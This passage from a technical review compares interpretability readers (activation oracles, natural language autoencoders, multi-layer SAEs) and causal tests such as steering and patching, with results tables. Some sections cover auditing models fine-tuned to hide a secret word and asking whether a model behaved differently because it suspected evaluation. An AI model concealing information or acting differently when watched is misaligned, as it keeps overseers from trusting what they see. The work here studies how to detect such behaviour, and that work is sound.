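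Strength matters less for additive injection. Doubling it improved the oracles' overall score only slightly, though their score for avoiding hallucinations rose from 79% to 85%. If v and h are at right angles, v supplies half the squared length of the sum at normal strength and 80% at double strength, so doubling the strength makes the placeholder's own content interfere less with what the oracle is meant to read.

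### Injecting at the matching layer

Meng and colleagues remove the gap between extraction and injection. They fine-tune Gemma 3 models to explain SAE features, and they add each feature's decoder direction at the layer where the SAE was trained:

$$h'_s = h_s + \alpha\, \bar{n}\, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The index s runs over the last four tokens of a fixed prompt, n̄ is the average activation length over those tokens, and α is 0.2. Training changes only the blocks after the injection layer, the final normalisation and the unembedding, so the stream at the injection layer keeps the format in which the SAE learned its features.

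A matching format is not enough without training. A language model judged whether Gemma-3-27B's explanations of SAE features agreed with the reference explanations from Neuronpedia, a public collection of these features. They agreed for 1.6% of features before any training and for 36.4% after training on 1,500 examples.

Accuracy fell as the injection layer moved toward the output. The table shows agreement on 1,000 unseen features after training on 12,000 examples. Layers are numbered from 0.

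| Model | Blocks | Injection layer | Blocks left | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 26 | 7 | 18 | 19.6% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 26 | 13 | 12 | 18.7% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 26 | 17 | 8 | 8.9% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 26 | 22 | 3 | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 9 | 24 | 32.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 17 | 16 | 29.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 22 | 11 | 21.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 29 | 4 | 11.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 16 | 45 | 48.1% |
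| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 31 | 30 | 39.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 40 | 21 | 40.3% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 53 | 8 | 24.5% |

Meng and colleagues suggest that a later injection leaves less computation for turning the vector into words. With three blocks left, Gemma-3-1B can do little to move the information to the next position and express it. Model size also matters, since Gemma-3-27B did better with eight blocks left than Gemma-3-1B did with eighteen.

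The experiment can't isolate this cause. Each layer has its own SAE, and Meng and colleagues warn that features may be harder to explain at some layers than at others. Later injection also leaves fewer blocks to train. The references may favour early layers as well, because they summarise the texts that activate a feature most strongly and can miss its effects on the output. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences, such as the one between layers 31 and 40 of the largest model, are weak evidence. Using a linear map to move the features of layer 53 back to layer 16, and explaining them there, would help to separate these causes.

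If the explanation is right, choosing an injection layer involves a trade-off. An oracle for Qwen3-8B that injects after the second block has 34 blocks left to process the vector but must learn to read an unfamiliar format. Injecting a layer 27 activation at layer 27 would avoid the unfamiliar format but leave only eight blocks. The low scores at late layers are therefore poor evidence that those layers contain less information, since the reader also has less computation available there.

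The strength α mattered only when it was very low. Agreement for the best-trained Gemma-3-27B reader was between 50.6% and 53.6% for every α from 0.1 to 1, but fell to 18.9% at 0.01. Tuning the strength can therefore take less time with this method than when training an NLA with a fixed scale.

### When to retrain

Trying the existing reader first takes little compute. Judging by the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a verbalizer will probably produce descriptions specific enough to suggest hypotheses when it reads a middle layer within about five layers of the one it was trained on. The trial should include some prompts where the answer is known and a shuffled comparison, in which each description is scored against a different prompt. If the known facts appear more often in the matched descriptions than in the shuffled ones, the reader is usable at that layer for facts of that kind.

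If the reader's descriptions are vague or garbled, the next thing to try is a linear map to the training layer, provided that layer also contains the information. Retraining the reader is better for recovering information the training layer lacks, because the map would tend to remove it.

Retraining is also worthwhile when a negative result matters. An auditor who finds a suspicious phrase with a mismatched reader can check it by other means. If the same reader finds nothing, the cause could be the model, the layer or the mismatch, and training a reader on that layer rules out the mismatch. If the Qwen2.5-7B result holds for other models, the first two layers and the last one need their own readers regardless.

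Readers differ greatly in how much compute they take to train. Meng and colleagues trained their largest SAE verbalizer in about two hours on four A100 GPUs, and it worked on a second SAE from the same layer without retraining. When training takes this little compute, as it also does for oracles for small models, retraining for a new layer is easier than determining whether the old reader still works. An NLA takes far more compute, so a trial and a map are worth the effort before retraining. Someone who needs only descriptions, without reconstruction scores, could fine-tune the existing verbalizer on summaries paired with activations from the new layer. This would skip the joint training, which takes the most compute, though nobody appears to have tested how well it works.

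Switching to a new fine-tuned version of the model is a weaker reason to retrain the reader than switching to a new layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that readers transferred well between fine-tuned versions, and retraining can make a reader worse. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hint at a secret word without saying it, then trained oracles on layer 18 of those copies. For the copies trained only on this game, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different secret and 35% for those trained on a copy with the same secret.

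Probes could still detect the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached them. They probably failed because the secret left a trace in every training activation but was never part of a correct answer, so they learned to ignore it. Someone auditing a fine-tuned model should therefore keep the original model's reader and compare its answers with those of any retrained reader.

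## Reading several layers at once

Someone who doesn't know which layer holds a fact can train a separate reader for each candidate layer, or train one reader that takes several layers at once. The second option differs from training on a mixture of depths, as Karvonen and colleagues did. Their oracles saw activations from three depths during training, but from only one depth per question.

Reading more layers at once doesn't always help. Joining all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-7B into one input gives a linear probe 28 × 3,584 = 100,352 weights, which makes it even easier to fit the training labels by chance. For probes, it is usually better to start by testing each layer separately. Combining layers makes more sense when testing a reader on each layer would take too much compute, or when people will ask about many things that become readable at different depths.

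### Oracles that read several layers

Niclas Luick, one of the researchers behind *Building Better Activation Oracles*, came up with the multilayer oracle and ran the first experiments. His method has four steps:

1. Run the target model once on the text and record the activations at N token positions in each of K layers.
2. Put the N × K vectors in a single row, grouped by layer, with all the positions from one layer before any from the next.
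3. Write a prompt with one placeholder token for each vector, in the same order, followed by the question.
4. Add each vector to the oracle's own stream at its placeholder, using the same formula as for a single layer.

The oracle can then attend to the layer most relevant to the question or combine information from several. With 20 positions and five layers, the prompt has 20 × 5 = 100 slots, compared with 20 for one layer. If the question and other text take up 30 tokens, the prompt grows from 50 tokens to 130. Recording the extra layers adds almost no computation, because the target model computes them anyway. Nearly all the extra computation happens in the oracle, during training and again for every question.

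The 80 extra slots could instead hold 80 more positions from one layer. Bauer and colleagues found that hallucinations fell roughly in proportion to the number of activations they supplied from additional positions. A fair test of extra layers would therefore let the single-layer oracle read 100 positions, but neither Bauer and colleagues nor Luick report such a test.

Luick trained his oracles on Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. He tested them on seven yes-or-no classification tasks they had not been trained on, using the activations at one token near the end of each text.

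| Model | Layers read together | Average accuracy on new tasks | Gain over the single-layer oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3 | 71.6–72.2% | 6.6–7.2 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | up to 76.4% | 8.7–11.4 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 3 | 75.6–77.5% | 5.8–7.7 points |

The ranges cover oracles trained on different amounts of data. Even the multi-layer oracles trained on about 400,000 examples beat single-layer oracles trained on about a million, so more training data can't explain the gain. On tasks that did appear in training, the extra layers made little difference.

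The largest gains were in judging whether a text was in English and whether a sentence referred to one individual, where reading six layers raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from about 60% to 80–90%. Luick suggests that such simple properties may be easiest to read in early layers, which an oracle reading the middle of the network would miss. If so, an oracle reading one early layer might do just as well, and he lists this as an experiment still to run.

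Both properties also belong to the text itself, so text inversion could explain these gains. The gains are therefore weak evidence that the extra layers reveal more of what the model has inferred. The answers were also sensitive to small changes in wording. Adding "Hi" to the start of one question about whether a model gives harmful information changed the answer from yes to no.

Bauer and colleagues later had an oracle for Qwen3-8B read five layers at once, 21 to 25, including layer 22, the best in their single-layer sweep. They report a gain of 0.05 on AObench, their set of tests for oracles, but don't make the baseline clear. Reading five layers improved on layer 22 alone by 0.05 if the baseline was layer 22, or by 0.025 if it was layer 18, the halfway layer.

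The largest improvement was on tasks about how a fine-tuned model differs from the original. Reading more layers also helped make the answers more specific. Bauer and colleagues warn that the longer input can lengthen training, and say a single layer at about 65% of the depth provides most of the gain. "Most" seems too strong, since in their figures layer 22 alone provides half of the total gain over layer 18 on the first interpretation and a third on the second.

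### An NLA with 28 input slots

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* goes further by giving the NLA's verbalizer 28 vectors from one token position in Qwen3-8B, one for each layer from 8 to 35, the final layer. The reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24. Processing the extra vectors takes little compute compared with writing the description.

The layer 24 activation is both the target and one of the 28 inputs, so the other 27 can't add any information about it. Training therefore gives the verbalizer no reward for describing a fact that exists only at layer 12. The extra layers can still help if a fact is faint at layer 24 but easy to read at layer 12, because mentioning it then improves the reconstruction. The researchers acknowledge that the verbalizer may leave out useful information from other layers if it doesn't help to rebuild layer 24.

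They tried to correct this by having the reconstructor rebuild layers 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24. In one version, the reconstructor had four extra tokens at the end of its input and predicted a different layer from each of the last five tokens. In the other, it predicted each layer from the reconstructor's own activation at the same depth. Neither version was clearly better than rebuilding layer 24 alone.

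The 28-layer NLA was more sensitive than the baseline to concepts that the researchers had added to the residual stream at layer 12. They call this unsurprising, because it reads layer 12 directly. The 28-layer NLA also recovered the six secret words that the baseline had read more easily from an early layer. This test also favoured the 28-layer NLA, since the researchers already knew that early layers helped with those words. A stronger test would use secrets chosen before anyone knew which layers they could be read from.

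On the other tests, the 28-layer NLA did about as well as the baseline or better. None of the researchers' changes to the NLA had much effect on its results in two tests. One was to determine whether a misleading hint had caused the model's wrong answer, and the other was to determine the age of a blog's author. The researchers suggest that the activations may contain little information about either, in which case reading more layers can't help.

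They also tried adding positions instead of layers, with an NLA that reads 12 consecutive tokens. It was better at placing a book in its historical period, but its descriptions tended to quote the text. The longest run copied word for word averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the baseline. A reconstructor that received only the last 12 tokens of text instead of a description reached an FVE of 0.64, while the 12-position NLA reached about 0.8. Copying the text could therefore convey much of what the descriptions need to. Reading extra layers at one position probably carries less risk of copying, because it doesn't give the verbalizer the neighbouring tokens so directly.

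### One dictionary for many layers

Training a separate SAE for each layer produces separate dictionaries, and someone then has to work out which feature at layer 10 corresponds to which at layer 11. To avoid this, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single SAE on activations from all of a model's layers, so that the layers share one dictionary. They treated each token's activation at each layer as a separate training example, so 1,000 tokens from a 24-layer model gave 24,000 examples. This takes about as much compute as training one SAE per layer on the same tokens.

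Because blocks only add to the stream, Lawson and colleagues expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay active afterwards. Instead, a feature was often active at a single layer for a given token, though that layer varied between tokens. They measured this by turning the strengths of feature j at token t into a distribution over layers:

$$P(\ell \mid t, j) = \frac{a_j(h_\ell^{(t)})}{\sum_{k} a_j(h_k^{(t)})}$$

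Here a_j is the feature's strength for one activation. If the feature has strength 3 at layer 5, strength 1 at layer 6 and zero elsewhere, the probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25 and the variance is 0.19. If it is active only at layer 5, the variance is zero. In the Pythia models, the average variance for one token was about 1–10% of a feature's variance across all tokens.

A change of format between layers could produce this pattern, so Lawson and colleagues also used tuned lenses to translate the layers into a more similar format before training. The pattern remained. Someone who looks for a feature at one layer may therefore miss it on tokens where it is active at a different layer. With the same settings, the method was less accurate on newer models, leaving 21% of the variance unexplained in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B, compared with 8–11% in the Pythia models.

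Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, use one list of feature strengths to describe several layers at once. Each layer has its own encoder and decoder, so a concept can change format between layers and still be a single feature. Lawson and colleagues had tried a related design that joined all the layers into one long vector, but abandoned it. One shared list of strengths can't show at which layer a feature is active for a particular token, and computing the list requires every layer's activation.

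Another approach is to choose one layer for each token. RouteSAE does this with a small trained network called a router, then passes that layer's activation to a shared SAE. When Zeng and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.2-1B, the router chose the same layer 99.4% of the time, so RouteSAE worked almost like a single-layer SAE. They attribute this to the router's training objective, which rewards reconstruction.

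Their own method, ScopeSAE, chooses the layer that matters most to the next-token prediction. For each layer, it computes

$$s_\ell = \nabla_{h_\ell} \log p(\text{next token}) \cdot h_\ell$$

ScopeSAE scores each layer by estimating how much the log-probability of the next token would fall if the activation at that layer were zero. It then standardises the scores across layers, picks the layer with the highest score, and trains a single SAE on the selected activations. Scoring the layers requires a backward pass through the model, which a fixed-layer SAE doesn't need.

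Zeng and colleagues compared ScopeSAE and RouteSAE, which could each select from layers 3 to 11, with an SAE that read only layer 11, at the usual three-quarters depth. Every SAE in the table keeps only a set number of the strongest features for each activation.

| Measure | Fixed layer 11 | RouteSAE | ScopeSAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable features | 2,916 | 2,784 | 5,319 |
| Interpretability, rated by GPT-4o from 1 to 5 | 4.15 | 4.25 | 4.44 |
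| Reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Divergence from the model's original predictions | 109 | 83 | 495 |
| Change in next-token loss when the reconstruction replaces the activation | +0.10 | +0.11 | −0.20 |

A crosscoder over the same nine layers scored 4.16 for interpretability and used only 8.8% of its features. ScopeSAE found almost twice as many interpretable features as the fixed-layer SAE, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. The main comparison uses the conventional layer, so it doesn't show whether a better fixed layer would narrow the gap.

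The negative change in loss means that Llama predicted text better with ScopeSAE's reconstruction than with its own activation. ScopeSAE uses the true next token to choose the layer, which might give it an advantage, but the loss still fell by about 0.2 when Zeng and colleagues used the model's own top prediction instead. They found that the SAE was discarding parts of the activation at right angles to the gradient of the prediction, and that adding these parts back raised the loss by 0.33.

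This filtering is useful for studying what drives a prediction. It could harm an audit, because a fact that the model isn't about to mention may lie in the parts that ScopeSAE discards. An auditor would do better with a crosscoder or separate SAEs, which don't select activations by their effect on the next token.

Choosing a layer for each token could also make a feature's meaning unclear, since the feature might represent something different at each depth. Zeng and colleagues checked 100 features and found that 87 always came from a single layer. These features look more stable than those Lawson and colleagues found, but ScopeSAE reads only one layer per token, so a feature has fewer chances to appear at several depths.

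### Combining layers for classification and similarity

Some people want a good vector for a classifier or for comparing texts, rather than a description of the activation. *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher, 2026) builds such a vector from all the layers of an unmodified model. The method averages each layer's activations over the tokens and treats the resulting vectors as nodes in a graph. A small trained network passes information between connected nodes, then pools them into one vector. In the preferred version, the Cayley-Encoder, each node has only four connections, arranged so that any two nodes are within a few steps of each other.

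The Cayley-Encoder was on average 33 percentage points more accurate than the last layer and 25 points more accurate than the best single layer across five classification tasks and four models. But it also has a trained nonlinear network, which could account for much of the gain. The table gives average accuracy over the five tasks for the two largest models in the main comparison, calculated from the published scores.

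| Representation | Llama3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 60.3% | 48.8% |
| Best single layer | 64.9% | 63.6% |
| Learned weighted average of all layers | 57.6% | 53.5% |
| Last layer with a trained MLP | 84.0% | 78.4% |
| All layers with the Cayley-Encoder | 88.2% | 89.7% |

In Llama3-8B, the Cayley-Encoder scores 28 points higher than the last layer alone, and an MLP on the last layer achieves almost 24 of those points. In Qwen3-8B, the Cayley-Encoder is 11 points ahead of the MLP, but the MLP reads the last layer, which is a poor starting point in that model. An MLP trained on the best layer might close much of the remaining gap, but that comparison is missing. The weighted average of layers does worse than the best single layer in both models.

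The similarity tasks are better evidence for combining layers, because an MLP on the last layer gives no consistent benefit there. On STSBenchmark, a set of sentence pairs rated for similarity, the Cayley-Encoder scored 2 to 9 points higher than the best single layer in all four models (correlation with human ratings, times 100). On BIOSSES, a similar set of biomedical sentence pairs, it scored 8 to 18 points lower than the best single layer in all four. Ulanovski and colleagues trained the encoder on STSBenchmark, so its way of combining layers may not have suited biomedical text. The single-layer baseline may also have had an advantage if they chose its layer using the test task.

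The encoder is little help in finding where information is stored. All the layers contributed about equally according to an attribution method, and giving the encoder each vector's layer of origin usually made it less accurate. Ulanovski and colleagues conclude that the exchange of information between layers matters more than the identity of any particular layer.

### How far apart the layers should be

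Activations from neighbouring layers are similar, and Lawson and colleagues found that this similarity increases with model size. They subtracted each layer's mean activation first, so a large component shared by all tokens doesn't explain the result. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap by fitting a linear map with an offset from one layer to a later one. In Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-9B, the maps explained a large share of the later layer's variance. In Gemma, which has 42 layers, this share fell as the gap grew from four layers to eight.

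A neighbouring layer therefore adds mostly redundant information, but redundancy can reduce noise. Suppose a reader estimates a property from each of K layers, and each estimate has error variance σ². If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the average of the estimates has error variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right)$$

With five layers and ρ = 0.9, the variance falls to 0.92σ², so the typical error shrinks by only 4%. With ρ = 0.5, it shrinks by 23%. The gain that Bauer and colleagues' oracle gets from reading layers 21 to 25 could come from this kind of averaging, or from facts that are readable at one of those layers but not at layer 22.

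Reading layers that are further apart improves coverage. Suppose a fact is readable in only six consecutive layers of a 36-block model, and their location is unknown. Reading layers 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29 would catch the fact unless the six readable layers are the last six. Reading layers 21 to 25 would miss it if it were readable only from layer 8 to layer 13. However, wider spacing can miss facts that are readable over a shorter range.

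Poduval and colleagues also found a way to make several layers less redundant. They train the first SAE normally and each later one only on what the map from the previous selected layer can't predict:

$$r = h_{\text{later}} - (A\,h_{\text{earlier}} + c)$$

A and c are the fitted matrix and offset. With seven layers of Gemma, classifiers using the method's five most useful features reached 0.901 accuracy, compared with 0.865 for ordinary SAEs. In Pythia, however, the method explained less of the activations' variance and was usually worse at removing an unwanted association without damaging other information.

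Poduval and colleagues compared gaps of four, six and eight layers, but their study can't identify the best spacing. All three gaps ran from layer 2 to layer 26, so they used seven, five and four layers respectively, and a wider gap also meant fewer SAEs and less compute. The researchers say that distance seems to matter but that their results don't show which layers to choose for a particular task.

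None of these studies compares contiguous and spread layers with the same number of slots. Comparing Luick's results with those of Bauer and colleagues can't settle the question either, because the two studies used different training data and tests. A direct comparison would train one oracle on layers 21 to 25 and another on layers 5, 11, 17, 23 and 29, using the same examples. With 20 positions, each would have 100 slots. A third oracle, reading 100 positions from layer 22, would show whether extra layers help more than extra tokens.

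Until someone runs that comparison, the choice depends on whether anyone knows where the information is. If a sweep has located it, adding neighbouring layers is reasonable, though the gain may be small. If not, as in most audits, layers spread across the model are the safer choice. Once the reader finds something, an ablation can show which layers its answer depends on, by replacing the activations one layer at a time with those from an unrelated prompt.

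## Checking that the model uses what was read at that layer

A probe that detects a property at layer 8 shows that the information is there, but later blocks may never use it. A property can also stay readable long after the last block that used it. To find the layers where a property affects the output, researchers change the activation at one layer, run the remaining blocks and measure how the output changes.

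A single probe can rely on both information the model uses and information the model ignores. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the SAE features that a probe relied on with those that the model's output depended on. Removing features that belonged to both groups flipped the model's output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe used. Removing the probe-only features changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour.

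### Steering, patching and removal

Steering adds a direction v to the activation, usually scaled to a fraction α of the activation's length. Patching replaces the activation with one from another run of the model. Removal subtracts the part of the activation that lies along v, which for a v of length one is

$$h \leftarrow h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

Suppose the activation is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (1, 0). Steering with α = 0.2 gives (4, 4), and removal gives (0, 4). Patching in the activation (−2, 5) from another run changes the second coordinate too.

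If steering along a direction changes the model's output, later blocks respond to that direction. This doesn't prove that the model relies on it in ordinary use, since steering may produce activations that never normally occur. If steering fails, the problem may be the direction rather than the layer. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered with a probe's weights at the layer where its probes worked about best, and the model's behaviour didn't change. Probes at later layers showed the effect fading within a few blocks. Steering eight neighbouring layers at once carried the effect through to the output. A different direction, the difference between the average activations of two classes, worked at a single layer. A probe's weights only have to separate the classes, so they may point partly along directions that later blocks ignore.

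Patching uses an activation the model actually produced, and it can succeed where steering fails. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) reports that steering along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength, while patching at the same depths changed the model's answers at particular layers. But patching swaps everything that differs between the two runs, so the prompts should differ only in the property of interest.

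A patching test also needs an upper bound, from patching all layers, and a baseline, from patching in random noise. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) patched activations from clean prompts into runs where typos and similar errors had made the model fail. In Qwen2.5-14B, patching all layers rescued 85% of the failures and patching in random noise rescued 20.5%. Single-layer patches rescued 73% in the first third of the network and 42% in the last third, but these figures are less impressive when compared with the noise result.

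Removing a direction tests whether the model depends on it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes small models that predict closing brackets. Probes could partly read how deeply the brackets were nested, but removing that information did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Patching traced the answer to the attention step of layer 1.

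When removing a direction causes harm, removing random directions is an essential control. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that the researchers damaged to imitate language disorders. Removing the direction thought to cause an impairment usually undid it, but so did removing random directions, and removal also damaged the language of healthy models. A lack of harm is also inconclusive, because the model may hold the same information at another token or in a form that one direction doesn't capture.

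### Edits that grow or fade

In a 28-block model, an edit at layer 4 passes through 23 later blocks, while an edit at layer 24 passes through only three. If each block enlarged the edit by 5%, the layer 4 edit would grow to 3.1 times its original size and the layer 24 edit to 1.16 times. If each block shrank it by 5%, they would end at 0.31 and 0.86 times their original sizes. A curve of effect against depth therefore reflects both what each layer contains and what later blocks do to the edit.

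Jing, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Layer Importance in Layer-wise Sparsity*, added random noise to one layer of LLaMA-2-7B at a time and tracked the resulting difference relative to the length of the stream. With noise 1% as long as the activation, the difference grew after early edits and shrank after middle and late ones. With noise a hundred times smaller, the difference grew whichever layer they edited. The stream's increasing length would make any edit relatively smaller, so length alone can't explain why only the larger edits shrank. Jing and colleagues suggest that larger edits trigger nonlinear steps, such as normalisation and attention, that pull the activation back towards its usual course.

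Steering vectors are often larger than this noise, but they can also fade. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the part of the edit along the injected direction decayed exponentially over the following layers. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) reports that models resist small changes at layer 2 more in some directions than in others, so a random vector is an imperfect control for a meaningful one.

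Some apparent repair may be a component's normal behavior rather than a reaction to the edit. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that models contain counterweights, components that normally oppose a signal in proportion to its strength. Suppose one component adds 10 to an answer's score and a counterweight responds by subtracting 4. Removing the first component also removes the counterweight's response, so the score falls by 6 instead of 10. The smaller drop looks like partial repair, even though the counterweight is responding to the signal as it always does. Across four models, 68 of the 81 downstream directions the researchers examined followed this pattern.

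Late edits have the opposite problem, because few layers remain to act on them. They can still work if the concept is already represented in the output's format. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) chooses the layer using a measure of how well the concept's representation aligns with that format. For one group of concepts in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 blocks, this method picked layer 24, where steering worked better than at the middle layer.

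A sweep of interventions should allow for these effects:

1. Choose a measure of behaviour, such as the probability of one answer or the share of replies that show a trait.
2. At each layer, compute the direction from that layer's own activations, or record the activation to patch in.
3. Edit one layer at a time. For steering, try several strengths, each set relative to the length of the stream at that layer.
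4. Repeat with several random vectors of the same length at the same layer.
5. Plot how far the real edit's effect exceeds the random one, using prompts that played no part in computing the direction.

### Emotions that are easier to steer before the readability peak

Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, ran such a sweep on emotions in models that accept text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a 28-block model, they compared probes across layers and then steered each layer separately. A separate classifier judged how joyful, angry or sad the resulting text was. Probe accuracy peaked at layer 27, the last one, but steering had almost no effect there. Steering toward joy worked best at layer 18, where it raised the classifier's average probability of joy by 0.19.

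They describe the gap as 26-fold, but that figure compares steering four layers at once with steering only layer 27. In the same experiment, steering only layer 18 had about seven times the effect of steering only layer 27, and both confidence intervals included zero. The full sweep is better evidence because it covers every layer and uses more samples.

The distance between the two peaks also makes the practical problem look larger than it is. The probes had reached 95% of their best accuracy by layer 20, which was the best layer for steering when the three emotions were combined. Choosing the start of the plateau instead of its highest point would have given a good layer for both probing and steering.

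The best steering layers in two other models were also near the middle or somewhat later. Wang, Dang and colleagues take this as a sign that the range is stable across architectures. However, the evidence from MiniCPM-o-4.5 is weak because steering four of its layers together barely increased joy, so the peak of its single-layer curve may not be meaningful.

### A conversation partner's expertise

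In *Encoded Early, Used Late*, Okamoto and Sarti (2026) studied a property that a model has to infer, the expertise of the other person in a conversation. Llama-3.3-70B played both sides of 28 conversations about planning a research project. The speakers ranged from a high-school student to a professor and never stated their credentials. Okamoto and Sarti recorded the activation just before the model's next turn at every fourth one of its 80 layers, from layer 0 to layer 76.

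Probes for the partner's level were most accurate at layer 8, at 79% compared with 25% for guessing. Their accuracy fell to near chance by layer 40. A classifier using simple features of the text, such as sentence length and hedging, reached only 32%. Probes for the speaker's own level, which its instructions described, stayed above 60% accuracy at every layer.

They then took pairs of conversations in which the partner's level differed and added the difference between the two activations to one of them. This is a patch, because h_target + (h_source − h_target) is just h_source. They measured the effect with a probe at the last layer:

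$$E = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{target}}}{p_{\text{source}} - p_{\text{target}}}$$

Here p is the probe's confidence in the source conversation's level. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect on the probe, and 1 means it had the full effect. Patches at layer 8, the most readable layer, scored 0.01. The score reached 0.86 at layer 36, which is 28 layers (35% of the network) later, and exceeded 0.90 from layer 40.

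The table puts this result beside the emotion study. Layers count from 0, and the percentages give the share of blocks that have run.

| Model | Property | Blocks | Most readable layer | Layer where editing works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Emotion | 28 | 27 (100%) | 20 (75%), best |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | Emotion | 32 | 25 (81%) | 15 (50%), best |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | Emotion | 36 | 10 (31%) | 19 (56%), best |
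| Llama-3.3-70B | Partner's expertise | 80 | 8 (11%) | 36 (46%), effect of 0.86 |

The readable layer can therefore come before or after the effective one, and no fixed correction would convert one into the other.

The expertise result is indirect evidence, because its main measure is another probe. In the second half of the network, partner-level probes are near chance on new conversations, so the last-layer probe may partly recognise the conversations it was trained on. Okamoto and Sarti also checked the five most probable next tokens. Patches at the first layers left 97% of them unchanged, compared with about 67% at layer 32. But the two conversations differ in wording as well as expertise, so the changed tokens don't show that the model began to treat its partner as more or less expert. Nobody measured whether its replies became simpler or more technical.

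The rise with depth could also have a more general cause. If the patch changes only the final token, later attention steps can still bring in information from the rest of the original conversation and dilute the patch. Earlier patches are followed by more of these steps, so the same curve might appear for almost any property. Patching the speaker's own level in the same way and comparing the two curves would show how much of the delay is specific to inferred expertise.

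### Shared reasoning features at different depths

Wang and colleagues studied chain-of-thought faithfulness, which is whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produces its answer. They removed the SAE features shared by the model's direct and reasoned answers. Removing the same number of random features hardly changed the answer's probability, so the effect of removing the shared features isn't just a result of damaging the activation.

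The effect usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers rather than at the last one. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, the peak was at layer 24 of 28 in Qwen3-1.7B (86% of the depth) and layer 31 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B (74%). The depth at which the effect was weakest varied more, at around 44% in Qwen3-1.7B and around 23% in the larger Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B had no clear trend, with strong effects at layers 18–20 and 23–25.

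Gemma-2-9B's effect also depended on the task, falling in late layers on multiple-choice questions but in early layers on school mathematics problems. Differences in SAE quality between layers could account for some of this variation. Wang and colleagues got similar curves from SAEs with other widths and sparsities, but the SAEs could still work better at some depths than at others.

Finding the same features in both runs was a poor guide to their causal effect. When the overlap was above its median, the causal effect was also above its median 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were unrelated.

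### Changing a planned rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA's description by editing it. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it normally ended the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model began the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into vectors, and the researchers steered the model with the difference between them at the line break and at the NLA's layer.

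This worked about half the time. At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the endings and "mouse" and "house" became the most common, but some lines came out garbled. Replacing the whole activation with the vector for the edited description did not change the rhyme. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the same kind of patch consistently produced "mouse". The NLA for that model read the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

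The researchers offer three possible explanations for the poor results in Opus. The plan may matter most at a different layer from the one the NLA reads, it may be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt it imperfectly. The success in Haiku fits the first explanation, but Haiku is a different model, so training a second NLA at another layer of Opus would be a fairer test of that explanation.

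Poor reconstruction alone also doesn't seem to explain why the rhyme survived. The patch removed the original activation, so a bad replacement should have disrupted the rhyme if the plan had existed only there. The result suggests that the model could still get "rabbit" from other tokens, or that later positions had already received it from an earlier layer.

Steering with "mouse" might also have made that word more likely without changing a plan. In another experiment, Opus had been told that even numbers earn a reward, though the user asked for an odd one. The researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised, and the resulting vector made Opus answer with an odd number more often than a random vector did. This is better evidence that the description captured something the model used, since the edit didn't name the answer.

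### When a reading is enough

A reading doesn't need a causal test when the conclusion depends only on the information being present. A probe that flags harmful requests can be judged by its errors on new prompts, whether or not the model uses the direction the probe reads. The NLA audit was meant to establish what information the model contained, so finding that information was enough.

A reading is also enough when it only suggests where to look and other evidence can check the suggestion. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. NLA descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to faulty training examples, which they could check directly, where the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

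Claims that the model acted because of what was read, such as that it refused a request because it suspected it was being evaluated, need a causal test. Choosing a layer to edit also needs one, and the test should use the same kind of change as the planned edit. Labiosa and colleagues found that patching results can mislead someone who plans to retrain a layer: on multi-step mathematics problems, small trainable adapters did the most damage in the early layers where patching had worked best.
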